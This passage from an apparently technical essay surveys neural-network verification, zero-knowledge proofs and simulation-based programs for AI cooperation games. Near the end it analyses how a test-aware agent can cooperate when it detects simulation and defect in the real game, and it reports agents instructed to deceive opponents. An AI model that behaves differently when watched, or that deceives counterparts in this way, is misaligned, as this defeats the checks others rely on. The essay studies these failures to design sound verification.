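where θ are the weights behind the commitment. To produce it, player 2 expresses the network as a circuit of basic arithmetic operations and runs a proving program on the circuit. Player 1 can check the result with far less computation and without seeing the weights.

This works for some networks that are far too large for certificates about behaviour. The zkGPT system produces a proof for GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, in under 25 seconds. The zkLLM system produces one for a model with 7 billion parameters. Such proofs scale better because each concerns a single run.

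They are therefore claims about single inputs, with supporting evidence. They don't show how the committed network would respond to any other input, or that player 2 carried out its decision.

The arithmetic may also differ. The circuits that Peng and colleagues describe calculate exactly, in a finite number system, so a floating-point network must first be converted. The converted network can make a different move from the original when an output is close to the threshold. If the players agree that the circuit's output decides the move, rounding no longer depends on the hardware, but any certificate about behaviour must then cover the converted network.

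Special hardware is an alternative that takes less computation. A secure processor can attest to the program it is running, with low overhead according to Peng and colleagues. Player 1 then has to trust the manufacturer, and trust that player 2, who may own the machine, hasn't tampered with it.

A rival needs the certificate and the proof of the run to refer to the same weights. If player 2 reveals the weights, player 1 can check the certificate and recalculate the commitment. If the weights must stay secret, player 2 could in principle give a zero-knowledge proof that a checker accepts a certificate for the committed weights. A Marabou-style checker is a good candidate because it only multiplies, adds and compares. But the circuit would have to include every one of those operations, so the proof for a large certificate would take a lot of computation to produce.

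## How far growth in verification could reach

People would most want to enter language models in a game between programs. These models are transformers that can have a trillion parameters or more. The networks in VNN-COMP's vision transformer benchmark have at most 76,000, and the best verifier still left more than a third of the queries about them unresolved. Transformers also use attention, an operation that is harder to bound than anything in an ordinary feed-forward network.

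### Why attention loosens bounds

A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which in an image classifier are patches of the image. In an attention layer, each token collects information from the others. The layer computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. To decide how much the current token should draw on token j, it multiplies the current token's query by token j's key, number by number, and adds up the products. Dividing the sum by a constant gives a score sⱼ. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the output is the weighted sum of the values:

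aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₗ exp(sₗ), y = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ.

The affine layers of a feed-forward network multiply input-dependent numbers only by fixed weights. Attention also multiplies input-dependent numbers by each other, first when it multiplies queries by keys and again when it multiplies the attention weights by the values.

For a single product qk, with q and k both between 0 and 1, bound propagation needs a linear function of q and k that is never less than qk. Either q or k works, since qk ≤ q and qk ≤ k. At q = 0.9 and k = 0.1, the product is 0.09, while the bound q gives 0.9 and the bound k gives 0.1. At q = 0.1 and k = 0.9, k is the looser bound instead. At q = k = 0.5, both bounds give 0.5, but the product is 0.25.

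These errors add up. In GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, each attention unit, called a head, computes a score s by adding 64 products and dividing by 8. If every product is 0.25 too high, the score is 2 too high, and exp(s) is about 7.4 times its true value.

Verification loses precision at softmax in a different way. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the attention weight on the first token lies between 0.5 and 0.7, on the second between 0.3 and 0.5, and on the third between 0.2 and 0.4. Taken separately, these ranges allow the first two weights to both equal 0.5. But the weights add up to 1 and the third is at least 0.2, so the first two add up to at most 0.8. Since the first is at least 0.5, the second is at most 0.3, and the gap between them is at least 0.2. A verifier that ignores that the weights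 add up to 1 can't prove that the first token always gets more attention than the second.

### Tighter bounds in 2026

The usual method for products always picks the same one of the two linear bounds. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, combine them instead. The smaller of q and k equals q − ReLU(q − k), and verifiers already know how to bound a ReLU from below by a line with slope α. This gives

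qk ≤ (1 − α)q + αk, for any α from 0 to 1,

so the verifier can search for a good α as α-CROWN does. Liu and colleagues tried this on ten sentiment classifiers, including one called TinyBERT, with 140 queries each. Most of the bounds became tighter. Huang, Wei and colleagues, in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, also use adjustable linear bounds for these products.

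The softmax step is easy once a verifier has limits on each score. To find the lowest possible output, the verifier sets the scores of tokens with small values to their upper limits and the scores of tokens with large values to their lower limits. Once the tokens are sorted by value, it only has to find where to divide the two groups. With 16 tokens, there are 17 possible places, compared with 65,536 combinations of high and low scores. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, prove that this gives the exact answer and that no method can do better using the score limits alone.

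Tests of the idea used small attention networks that classify handwritten digits. The table gives the share of correctly classified images for which each method proved robustness.

| Task | Tokens | Allowed change per pixel | CROWN | With exact softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 16 | 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
| 0 or 1 | 16 | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| 0 or 1 | 16 | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| 0 or 1 | 49 | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
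| All ten digits | 16 | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| All ten digits | 16 | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The gains are large, but telling a 0 from a 1 is about the easiest task in image recognition, and most proofs still fail when the network has to tell all ten digits apart.

In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) argues that transformers are hard to verify because attention multiplies queries by keys. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi attribute the difficulty to softmax, but Ataei has the stronger case. If the query is fixed, a computer can find the exact worst case for one attention head in polynomial time, even with softmax included. If the query varies too, the problem is NP-hard even with only two tokens. Even a good approximation is then hard to find once the scores can move by a constant amount.

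Ataei's own method bounds scores and values together, and its error shrinks with the square of the radius. Halving the radius halves the range of possible outputs but quarters the error, so the error shrinks relative to the range. On the heads of GPT-2 small, the bounds were typically 4 to 20 times tighter than CROWN's. Each bound covers one head, and the model has 144 heads and many other layers.

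Zhang and colleagues went further and bounded the output of all of GPT-2 small. They also tried GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters, where their method certified 41.1% of cases at about 2,700 seconds per sample. One reason to discount these results is that the bounds across layers rely on an error estimate from samples. Zhang and colleagues double this estimate for safety, but that doesn't prove the bounds are sound. They found no counterexample in 450 tests, and they also have a looser formula that needs no sampling.

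The other reason is that the input sets are small. Zhang and colleagues vary the lists of numbers that represent the tokens, and calculate that a radius of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3–7% of the distance to the nearest change of token. A region that small contains no text other than the original. For a player that reads its counterpart as text, running the model once on the original would therefore check every text in the region.

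### What theory rules out for transformers

The problem in *Reluplex* was at least decidable, meaning that a complete verifier can answer every query about a ReLU network given enough time. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) examines whether the same holds for the problem of determining if any input makes a given transformer accept. Searching for a counterexample is a problem of this kind.

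For some classes of transformers, no algorithm can answer this question in every case. The proof uses an idealised model, which assumes that inputs can be of any length, that scores can come from a rich class of functions, and that attention uses "hardmax", which puts all the weight on the highest score. Limiting the input length makes the problem decidable, though still hard. With fixed-width arithmetic, the problem is decidable for transformers whose position markers repeat periodically, and it lies in the complexity class NEXPTIME, which allows the evidence for a "yes" answer to be exponentially long.

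Real language models have a maximum input length and round their numbers, so undecidability doesn't apply to them, but they still have too many possible inputs to check one by one. With 50,000 possible tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ inputs of 1,000 tokens. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) note in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a sound verifier that can only run the model needs, in the worst case, as many runs as there are inputs. Verifiers avoid this limit by using the model's weights.

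Agarwal and colleagues propose to replace the model with a weighted automaton, a simpler machine for which many questions have known algorithms. They do this approximately for a transformer with a single attention layer, then test statistically whether a model's outputs match an automaton's. A proof about the automaton would therefore carry over to the model only with some probability and some error.

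### Twenty-four doublings

The largest language models, with around 10¹² parameters, are about 13 million times the size of the competition's vision transformers, which have 76,000. That is a gap of 23.6 doublings. If the size verifiers can handle doubles once a year, they would reach a trillion parameters in about 24 years, around 2050. With two doublings a year, it would take about 12 years, until about 2038.

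Both rates are assumptions, and the record so far supports neither:

| Measure | Start | End | Doublings a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest benchmark network, 2017–2022 | 13,305 | 138 million | 2.7 |
| Largest benchmark network, 2022–2026 | 138 million | 138 million | 0 |
| Competition's vision transformers, 2023–2026 | 76,000 | 76,000 | 0 |

The growth rates of zero partly reflect which benchmarks people chose to propose, since nobody has tried to enlarge these networks every year. Counting GPT-2 medium as the successor to the 2023 vision transformers gives a rate of about four doublings a year.

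*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) makes verification look even more scalable. It describes a verifier that handles language models with up to 70 billion parameters. For a single prompt, the verifier calculates lower and upper bounds on the probability that the response passes a given test. It runs the model to get the probability of each possible next token, then follows the most likely continuations first. Suppose it has found responses with a total probability of 0.7 that pass and 0.2 that fail. The true probability of passing is then between 0.7 and 0.8. These bounds are sound at every stage, and more runs tighten them.

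By parameter count, that is nearly 20 of the 24 doublings. But the claim covers only one prompt, so it is close to a point statement about the model's probabilities, and changing a word of the prompt requires a new calculation. Model size matters little here because the verifier only runs the model forwards. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) predicts that verifying "individual properties" will become feasible for models with billions of parameters, and it is already feasible for properties as narrow as these.

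The competition also pairs large networks with small input sets. Ladner and colleagues list a benchmark of image generators, some with transformer layers, that have up to 68 million parameters, but its queries vary only five input numbers. A forecast of verification for cooperation conditions would have to account for the size of both the input set and the network.

Enlarging the input set may well be the harder part. In the Reluplex experiment on one ACAS Xu input, a radius ten times as large took about 2,400 times as long, so each doubling of the radius multiplied the time by about ten. Going from a change of 1/255 per colour value to the full range takes eight doublings. If the time rose at the same rate and verifiers doubled in speed every year, reaching the full range would take another 27 years. This estimate is crude because it extrapolates from a network with five inputs to images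 with 3,072, where the time probably rises faster. However, better methods can produce sudden jumps. *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert et al., 2021) introduced DeepT, a verifier that certified radii on average 28 times larger than before.

The largest models are also growing, and DeepSeek-V4 already has 1.6 trillion parameters. If the largest models keep doubling in size every year, verifiers will never catch up if the size of network they can handle also doubles once a year. If that size doubles twice a year, catching up will take 24 years, instead of the 12 it would take if models stopped growing.

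### Faster computers and smaller proofs

Faster hardware helps least when the number of cases is the bottleneck. If each additional unstable unit doubles the number of cases, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more unstable units in the same time, and networks can have millions of units. Faster hardware reduces verification time in proportion to its speed when there are few cases and each takes a lot of computation, as with the single-pixel queries about VGGNet16.

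A more promising approach is to split the model instead of the query. A transformer is a stack of similar blocks. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose to verify each block separately:

1. Choose a box of possible inputs for every block.
2. For each block, prove that every input in its box leads to an output in the next block's box.
3. Prove the property of interest from the last box.

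The number of queries then grows only with the number of blocks. A compositional proof also stops errors from building up unnoticed, because each output must fit into a box of fixed size and any excess shows up immediately as a failed query. Without this check, bounds that came out 10% too wide at every block would be about three times too wide after 12 blocks and more than 9,000 times too wide after 96.

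So far the boxes don't fit together. For layer 6 of GPT-2, the box that Ladner and Althoff could handle was about five times too small. Enlarging it would loosen the bounds on that block's output, so the next block would need a larger box too. Ladner and Althoff suggest using more computing time or retraining the blocks that cause trouble.

Ladner and Althoff studied interpretable replacement networks, which imitate one part of a language model, in this case GPT-2, using features that people can label. They certified a limit on how far the replacement could differ from the original when someone swaps words for synonyms. Retraining the replacement with the verifier's bounds in the loss lowered that limit by about 90%, but they did not retrain GPT-2 itself.

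The language model may need retraining more than it needs a stronger verifier. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-word prediction in 21% of cases. No verifier could prove robustness in those cases, because GPT-2 is not robust in them. Certified training can make properties true as well as easier to prove, but nobody has shown how much it would reduce a large language model's performance. It reduces the performance of image classifiers considerably. A player that wants its network to be trusted in a game has more reason than most developers to accept this loss.

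### Tools that AI systems write

Vibecheck is the best evidence that AI can speed up the field. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, mostly using the Opus 4.8 model. It came second in its first competition, settling only 56 fewer queries in the regular track than alpha-beta-CROWN, which a large team has improved for years. Wehbe and Bak also work on nnenum, an established verifier that finished eleventh, so the AI system had expert guidance.

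According to the team's description, reproduced by Ladner and colleagues, Vibecheck combines bound propagation, zonotopes, optimised slopes and other known techniques with a "maybe new" way of running branch and bound on a GPU. Vibecheck therefore shows that AI can quickly match the best existing engineering. Getting much further would take new ideas, because tools with nearly the same methods run into the same explosion of cases.

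AI theorem provers search for proofs in a formal system, as FairBot does, but neural networks may be too large for them to handle directly. The provers usually work in languages such as Lean, where a computer checks every step. Daggitt (2026) warns in a talk that just writing a network in such a language may crash the system, because even small networks have tens of millions of parameters. Compiling a query about images is also too slow, because it contains millions of variables and constraints. The usual remedy is to send the query to an ordinary verifier and import the answer, which again raises the question of whether to trust that verifier.

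Proofs about trained weights also differ from the proofs AI has had most success with. A mathematical theorem often has a short proof that depends on one good idea, whereas a robustness proof with half a million cases is mostly arithmetic. A cleverer prover can't skip that arithmetic unless the network has structure to exploit. Theorem provers are more useful for proving, once, that a verification method is sound for every network. Ladner and Althoff, for instance, had AI tools formalise the proofs behind their method in Lean.

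### Proofs from understanding the mechanism

Trained networks often do have structure. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what individual parts of a network compute, and its findings could make proofs shorter. Gross and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, where they sought to prove a lower bound on the accuracy of a transformer that has one attention layer and returns the largest of K input numbers.

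The obvious proof runs the network on every input. If the numbers range from 0 to 63 and K is 4, that takes 64⁴, or about 17 million runs. If somebody works out that the network attends most to the largest number and then copies it to the output, a proof can check these two steps separately, on a few numbers at a time, which takes far fewer calculations. Gross and colleagues found that proofs based on more understanding of the network were shorter.

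But an explanation never accounts for every weight exactly. Subtracting the part that fits the explanation leaves a remainder that looks like noise. The errors from these remainders would mostly cancel in practice, but the proof has to use the worst case for each one. These worst cases add up from step to step, and a deeper network has more steps. Gross and colleagues name these "compounding structureless errors" as a key obstacle.

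Later research has treated this mainly as a way to grade explanations. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which cites two follow-up studies, a more faithful explanation leads to a tighter bound and a proof that takes less computation. Less faithful explanations have the opposite effect, and many current explanations are not very faithful. When Ladner and Althoff replaced one word with a synonym, more than half of the 20 most active features in one of GPT-2's replacement networks changed in the most affected layer. When a language model rephrased the sentence, almost all of them changed.

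*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verifies one narrow skill, closing quotation marks, in a network the size of GPT-2. The network was modified for the proof, so the proof doesn't describe the mechanism in the original model. It also covers only a declared set of prompts, and the paper gives an example of a prompt outside that set on which the claim fails. Any other set of prompts needs new certificates. To certify a cooperation condition, the declared set would have to contain descriptions of all relevant counterparts. Someone would first have to find a mechanism in the network that responds to them in an orderly way.

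### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The NP-completeness of verification does not establish how slow a verifier has to be. Many arguments therefore assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999. It states that, for some ε > 0, no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT formula with n variables in time 2^(εn). Sälzer and Lange's construction turns a formula with n variables and m clauses into a network with 2n + m ReLU units. Under the hypothesis, the time to verify the hardest networks must therefore grow exponentially with the number of units.

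In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis with algorithms that AI systems had found. As Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, report, these solve 3-SAT in time

2^(O(n log log n / √log n)).

The exponent still grows with n, but slightly more slowly than n, which is enough to make the hypothesis false. Lower bounds that depended on it, including the exponential one for verification, are no longer supported.

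A slightly weaker bound can replace it. Brunner and colleagues use the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which the new algorithms don't contradict. They prove it equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε > 0. They also give a general rule for extending this limit to other problems. Applying the rule to Sälzer and Lange's construction excludes verifiers that take time 2^(u^(1−ε)), up to a polynomial factor, on every network with u ReLU units. Such results limit how slowly running time can grow but don't give a bound for any particular size. Still, the change in the exponent is small. With ε = 0.01, an exponent of 300 becomes about 283. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) explores another assumption on which to rebuild lower bounds.

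NP-hardness doesn't depend on either hypothesis. A polynomial-time verifier would still prove that P = NP, and that question remains open.

The new algorithms also don't make existing verifiers faster. Sälzer and Lange translate 3-SAT into verification, but a speedup would need a translation from verification into 3-SAT that adds very few variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives an example in which extra variables easily remove the gain. Some graph problems require the solution to be connected, and a natural way to express this takes about n log n variables. The new running time is then no longer subexponential in n. A formula for a neural network would have to express all the arithmetic on its weights, which seems to need at least as many variables.

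*Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026) gives a general method that needs no special translation. If a machine can guess a solution to a problem and check it in t steps, an ordinary algorithm can solve the problem in time 2^(O(t log log t / √log t)). But checking a counterexample means reading the network's weights, so t is at least 13,305 for an ACAS Xu network, while trying every on/off combination of its 300 units takes only 2³⁰⁰ cases. To match that, the new method would have to shrink the exponent by a factor of more than 44, and at this size it barely shrinks it at all.

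Even for 3-SAT, the algorithms are unusable in practice. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) calculates how large a formula must be before Anthropic's algorithm beats older ones. After several improvements, the figure for formulas with as many clauses as variables is about 2⁴²⁰ clauses, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For 3-SAT in general, the estimated number of variables has about 2.6 billion digits, and Majdoddin proves that no algorithm in the same family can beat the older ones below roughly 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, so better constants won't make these algorithms usable.

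The refutation matters more as evidence of what AI systems can do in research. They overturned a hypothesis that many computer scientists had built on for over 25 years. They might also find a verification method that is fast on trained networks. No known result rules this out, because the hardness proofs concern networks constructed to be hard to verify.

### What an instant verifier would leave open

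Even if such research succeeded completely and produced a verifier that could answer any precise query about fixed networks correctly and instantly, that verifier would remove only some of the obstacles to cooperation.

| Obstacle | What would reduce it |
|---|---|
| Loose bounds on attention | better algorithms |
| Too many cases | better algorithms, certified training, faster hardware |
| Networks with a trillion parameters | faster hardware, block-by-block proofs |
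| Long certificates | better algorithms, more storage |
| What counts as cooperation | a decision by the players or their designers |
| Which counterparts to consider | rules about what players may submit |
| Players that reason about each other's proofs | limits on the players, or arguments like Löb's |

The verifier would still need a condition to check. In the shared cluster example, it could prove at once that an agent's account stays within half of the machine time, but the agent could still use a second account. The designers could use the verifier to find unusual outputs that satisfy their condition, spot a loophole and add a clause to close it. This would help a little, but the verifier could find only loopholes that exist in their model of the cluster.

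Someone would also still have to choose the class of counterparts. The verifier could handle far larger classes than today's tools, but a claim about a larger class is more likely to be false. If a player's network cannot distinguish a cooperator from a defector in the class, a faster verifier would only find the resulting failure sooner. For a claim to be both true and useful, the players would need rules that keep such defectors out.

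Because of self-reference, no verifier, however fast, can correctly answer every question about programs that consult it. Suppose the players are two programs, P and Q, that can consult the verifier before they move. P uses it to check whether Q will cooperate, and cooperates only if the answer is yes. Q uses it to check whether P will cooperate, and cooperates only if the answer is no. If both answers were correct, P's move would both match Q's and differ from it, which is impossible.

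Programs with limited searches avoid the contradiction, but more computation doesn't bring them closer to predicting each other by brute force. Doubling the length of the proofs a player considers roughly squares the number of strings it has to examine, so the record of its search outgrows the proofs its counterpart can find, even if the counterpart doubles its limit too. Two FairBots would still need the short proof that Löb's theorem provides.

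## Weaker guarantees and simpler players

Players may not need full proofs about large networks, because they can accept weaker evidence or submit something simpler than a network. Both options have drawbacks, but these don't always affect the same condition for cooperation.

### Running the counterpart

A program that runs its counterpart and copies the move needs no proof, but two such programs would run each other forever. In 2019, Oesterheld proposed the ε-grounded FairBot as a solution. It cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs its counterpart's program on its own code and copies the resulting move.

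When two of these programs meet, the first may run the second, which may run the first again, and so on. At each level, the program has probability ε of cooperating without running anything, which ends the chain. The probability that the chain goes beyond n levels is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, so the programs halt with probability 1. The average chain has 1/ε levels. With ε = 0.1, that is ten levels, and only about one chain in 200 goes beyond 50. The program at the last level cooperates and each program above copies the one below it, so both players cooperate with probability 1.

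A program that always defects can exploit the outright cooperation. With Critch's payoffs, the grounded FairBot gets 0 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, so its expected payoff is 1 − ε, which is ε less than the 1 it would get by defecting. The defector's expected payoff is 3ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε.

| ε | Average levels in a chain | FairBot's payoff against a defector | Defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
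| 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 | 1.02 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |

At ε = 0.5, a defector does as well as a cooperator. Above that, two grounded FairBots no longer form a program equilibrium. The limit is 2/3 in Oesterheld's paper, which uses payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation and 4 for exploiting a cooperator.

The grounded FairBot fully preserves conditional cooperation, because it cooperates with a counterpart that is certain to cooperate, whether or not it runs that counterpart. It also remains unexploitable except with probability ε, when it cooperates without running the counterpart.

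Randomness also removes the contradiction that arises when a deterministic program plays a contrarian, which runs its counterpart and does the opposite. If the grounded FairBot cooperates with probability p, the contrarian cooperates with probability 1 − p, so p = ε + (1 − ε)(1 − p), which gives p = 1/(2 − ε). With ε = 0.1, the grounded FairBot cooperates 53% of the time and the contrarian 47%. The contrarian earns 1.58 on average, less than the 2 it would get by always cooperating.

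Oesterheld uses Löb's theorem to show that the grounded FairBot also cooperates with the proof-based FairBot. If there is a proof that the grounded FairBot cooperates, the proof-based one cooperates, and so the grounded one does too. In practice, the grounded FairBot would usually have to run the other program's entire proof search, which could take far too long.

### Which outcomes simulation can sustain

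The method fails with three players. If each program runs both of the others with probability 1 − ε, each run starts 2 − 2ε new runs on average. When ε is below one half, this average is more than one, so the runs may multiply without end.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by having the programs simulate a repeated game. All the programs read the same list of random numbers, and each counts the entries before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, the program makes its opening move. Otherwise it runs every program, including itself, on shortened versions of the list, which stand for earlier rounds, and chooses its move based on the resulting history. The programs halt with probability 1. They need to store their results, because for small ε they would otherwise repeat simulations so often that the average running time would be infinite. With storage, the average is polynomial in 1/ε.

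Cooper and colleagues prove that these programs can sustain, in equilibrium, any average payoffs the players could achieve by coordinating their moves, as long as each player gets more than the minimum the others could hold it to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that minimum is 1, so mutual cooperation qualifies. So does a lopsided deal in which player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates 60% of the time, which gives player 1 an average of 1.2 and player 2 an average of 2.4. Simulation can enforce either deal, so the players still have to agree on which one to use.

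In some games, programs that simulate each other need shared random numbers to sustain every outcome that Tennenholtz's text-comparing programs can. They don't need them if each payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the players. Critch's Prisoner's Dilemma has this form, since cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the counterpart's by 2.

The counterexample is a game in which three pirates share 30 gold pieces. If one pirate steals, the other two can stop the theft only by both hiring a lawyer. Suppose one pirate steals with probability ¾. The other two run separate simulations with separate random numbers, so in many cases only one of them predicts the theft. As a result, the thief averages more than the 10 pieces that an honest pirate gets.

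### Opaque, random and test-aware networks

Simulation uses only the counterpart's output, so it doesn't matter how opaque the network is. But player 1 has to be able to run the network on the exact input the network will face. Having the weights is enough, as is an online service that answers queries, provided player 1 has evidence, such as a zero-knowledge proof of the run, that the same network makes the real move.

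If the network chooses its move at random, the simulated move and the real one may differ. Suppose the counterpart cooperates with probability 0.9 and ε = 0.1. The grounded FairBot then cooperates with probability 0.91, and in about 9% of games it cooperates while the counterpart defects. Unexploitability therefore fails in individual games, but the counterpart still has no incentive to defect more often. If it cooperates with probability p, its average payoff is 1.2 + 0.8p, which is highest at p = 1. If shared random numbers are available, Cooper and colleagues' programs can also detect and punish a simulated program that uses a private source of randomness.

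A network that recognises simulations is more dangerous because it can cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game. In Cooper and colleagues' design, a program can't tell that it is being simulated. But an agent with access to other software might notice a wrong clock or a payment account that doesn't work.

Even a weak clue about whether it is being simulated can let an agent do better against a grounded FairBot than it would by cooperating honestly. Suppose the clue is right with probability a, both in simulations and in the real game, and the agent cooperates if the clue indicates a simulation and defects otherwise. Against a grounded FairBot with ε = 0.1, its average payoff is 0.2 + 2.8a, which exceeds the 2 it would get from honest cooperation once a is above about 64%. With a perfect clue, it exploits the grounded FairBot every time.

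### Programs that language models write

A language model can also write a short program to play for it, so that the counterpart reads code instead of weights. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* first tests whether models understand such code, using 239 programs that people wrote for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. For each one, the model must predict whether the program will cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates.

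The best of 12 models, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the correct answer for 87.6% of the original programs, and for 84.2% after the researchers replaced the names in the code with random strings. Newer models would probably do better. But the researchers got the correct answers by running the programs, which is quick and conclusive for a program without randomness. A player needs to reason about code only for claims that running it can't settle, such as how a program treats every possible counterpart, and the test contains no such claims.

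In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs to play against each other. A match had ten stages. At each stage after the first, each agent saw the other's previous program. They then described a new strategy in words and turned it into Python code, which played ten rounds. Some agents had instructions only to maximise their score, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive where it helped. Each pairing played ten matches.

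The deceptive agents tried to exploit their counterparts most often but didn't score much higher than them. The cooperative agents lost some points to the other two types. The programs inspected each other's code mostly in the first stage. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler over time, and many ended up close to tit-for-tat, which begins by cooperating and then copies the counterpart's last move. Tit-for-tat doesn't require reading code, so much of the cooperation probably came from repetition, which a one-shot game doesn't have.

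The researchers also calculated what would happen in a population where the more successful types spread. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable. Each was stable only against the other two types in the experiment, whereas a program equilibrium has to withstand every possible program.

Lin and colleagues had o4-mini improve one player's program while the other's stayed fixed, then swapped the roles. The model received error messages and game scores as feedback. In three simple coordination games, the players quickly reached the best outcome. In a harder game, where two players gather food on a grid, the scores were unstable, and the method kept the best pair of programs found.

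All the tasks were cooperative, so neither player had a reason to exploit the other, and the experiments don't test unexploitability. The finished programs also don't read the counterpart's code during the game. Each is a response to one version of the counterpart, so the model has to write a new program if the counterpart changes.

### Proofs about short programs

Neither experiment included formal proofs about the programs. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, a 2026 workshop paper, shows that such proofs are possible for programs like FairBot. It formalises nine programs in Lean and proves the outcome of each of the 45 pairings, including each program against itself. People wrote these proofs. An AI system then proved 40 of the 45 outcomes again without help, starting from descriptions of the strategies in ordinary language.

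The same team's later formalisation, by Duclaux and colleagues, has about 159,000 lines. Agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of it in about two months. Lean checks every proof, so readers don't have to trust the agents, but they do have to trust the definitions that give the theorems their meaning. The team added ten of these definitions to an existing library of logic.

Duclaux and colleagues used the outcomes for eight programs to calculate every equilibrium among them. The equilibria fall into three groups. In one, both players always cooperate, and in another they always defect. In the third, each player picks at random among three programs, and both cooperate in 11 of 18 games on average. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players choose FairBot with a probability of at least 1/9. When the team simulated populations in which successful programs spread, every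 starting mixture they tried ended in full cooperation. With ten programs, 97.5% of starting mixtures did.

The later paper also weakens the assumption that players can read each other's code. Instead of the code, a program receives a list of possible counterparts with a probability for each. An adapted FairBot tries to prove that each candidate cooperates, and it cooperates if the candidates with proofs have a total probability of at least α. This program is exploitable, since the real counterpart may be one of the other candidates. If the probabilities were accurate, the risk would be at most 1 − α, but player 2 can deliberately submit a defector that looks like a cooperator. In the experiments, more information about the counterpart generally led to more cooperation.

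With readable code, both cooperation conditions can hold to the extent they do for FairBot, and the proof is valid no matter which model wrote the program. But the proof covers only the program's move, so in the shared cluster example the model could still run extra jobs through a second account. The proof also doesn't show that the program matches the strategy the model described, or which program the model will submit next time. If the program consults the model during the game, the network is again part of the player, and all the difficulties of verifying it return.

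Readable code is therefore most useful when the program controls everything that matters. For instance, the cluster's scheduler could take its allocation directly from the two programs and refuse all other jobs.

### Bounds on probabilities

If the network itself has to play, a player can settle for a bound on the network's probability of cooperating. BEAVER, a verifier by Wadhwa and colleagues, calculates bounds of this kind for a single prompt. They tested it on five open-weight models, with 300 prompts per task. Most of the prompts were designed to provoke bad behaviour, and responses were limited to 16 or 32 tokens. A prompt counts as safe if the lower bound on the probability of an acceptable response is at least 90%, as risky if the upper bound is below 90%, and as undecided otherwise.

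| Model | Insecure code: safe | risky | open | Toxic text: safe | risky | open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 | 103 | 143 | 142 | 54 | 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 59 | 117 | 124 | 1 | 281 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 19 | 120 | 161 | 0 | 262 | 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 57 | 97 | 146 | 74 | 93 | 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 25 | 155 | 120 | 1 | 279 | 20 |

Each prompt took about two minutes. In the tests for insecure code, 40% to 54% of the prompts remained unresolved, although each query covered only one prompt and a very short response. Longer responses are harder because the number of likely continuations to follow grows with length.

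A player could keep the response short by asking for a one-word move, but many models write out their reasoning first. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled such reasoning from two models and then bounded only the final answer. When the reasoning contained a draft of secure code, the answer still had more than a 10% chance of being insecure in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other. A counterpart's reasoning is therefore unreliable evidence of its move.

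*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) uses a related method that follows only the most likely tokens at each step. If these tokens cover 90% of the probability at each step, the analysis covers about 35% of the probability of all ten-token responses.

### Average cases and worst cases

A bound for one prompt holds even if a rival chose the prompt. Player 1 can wait until player 2 has committed to a program and then calculate the probability that this program cooperates.

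To cover many prompts, researchers usually sample from a distribution. In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) present a programming language for describing such distributions. In one application, they combined sampled prompts with BEAVER's bounds and found with 95% confidence that Qwen3-4B had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under a distribution of adversarial prompts. They argue that statistical guarantees are the strongest available for real deployments. That may be right for a model that meets ordinary users, but such guarantees are too weak for a player whose counterpart can search for the exceptions.

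Suppose player 1 tests network A on 300 counterparts drawn at random from some distribution, and none of them exploits it. Player 1 can then be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the counterparts in the distribution would exploit A. This is useful if A's future counterparts come from the same distribution. But if the true share is 1%, a rival who can run A on 300 random candidates has a 95% chance of finding one that exploits it. If the share is one in a million, the rival needs about three million candidates for the same chance, which may still be feasible. The rival can also try candidates from outside the distribution, for which the test provides no guarantee.

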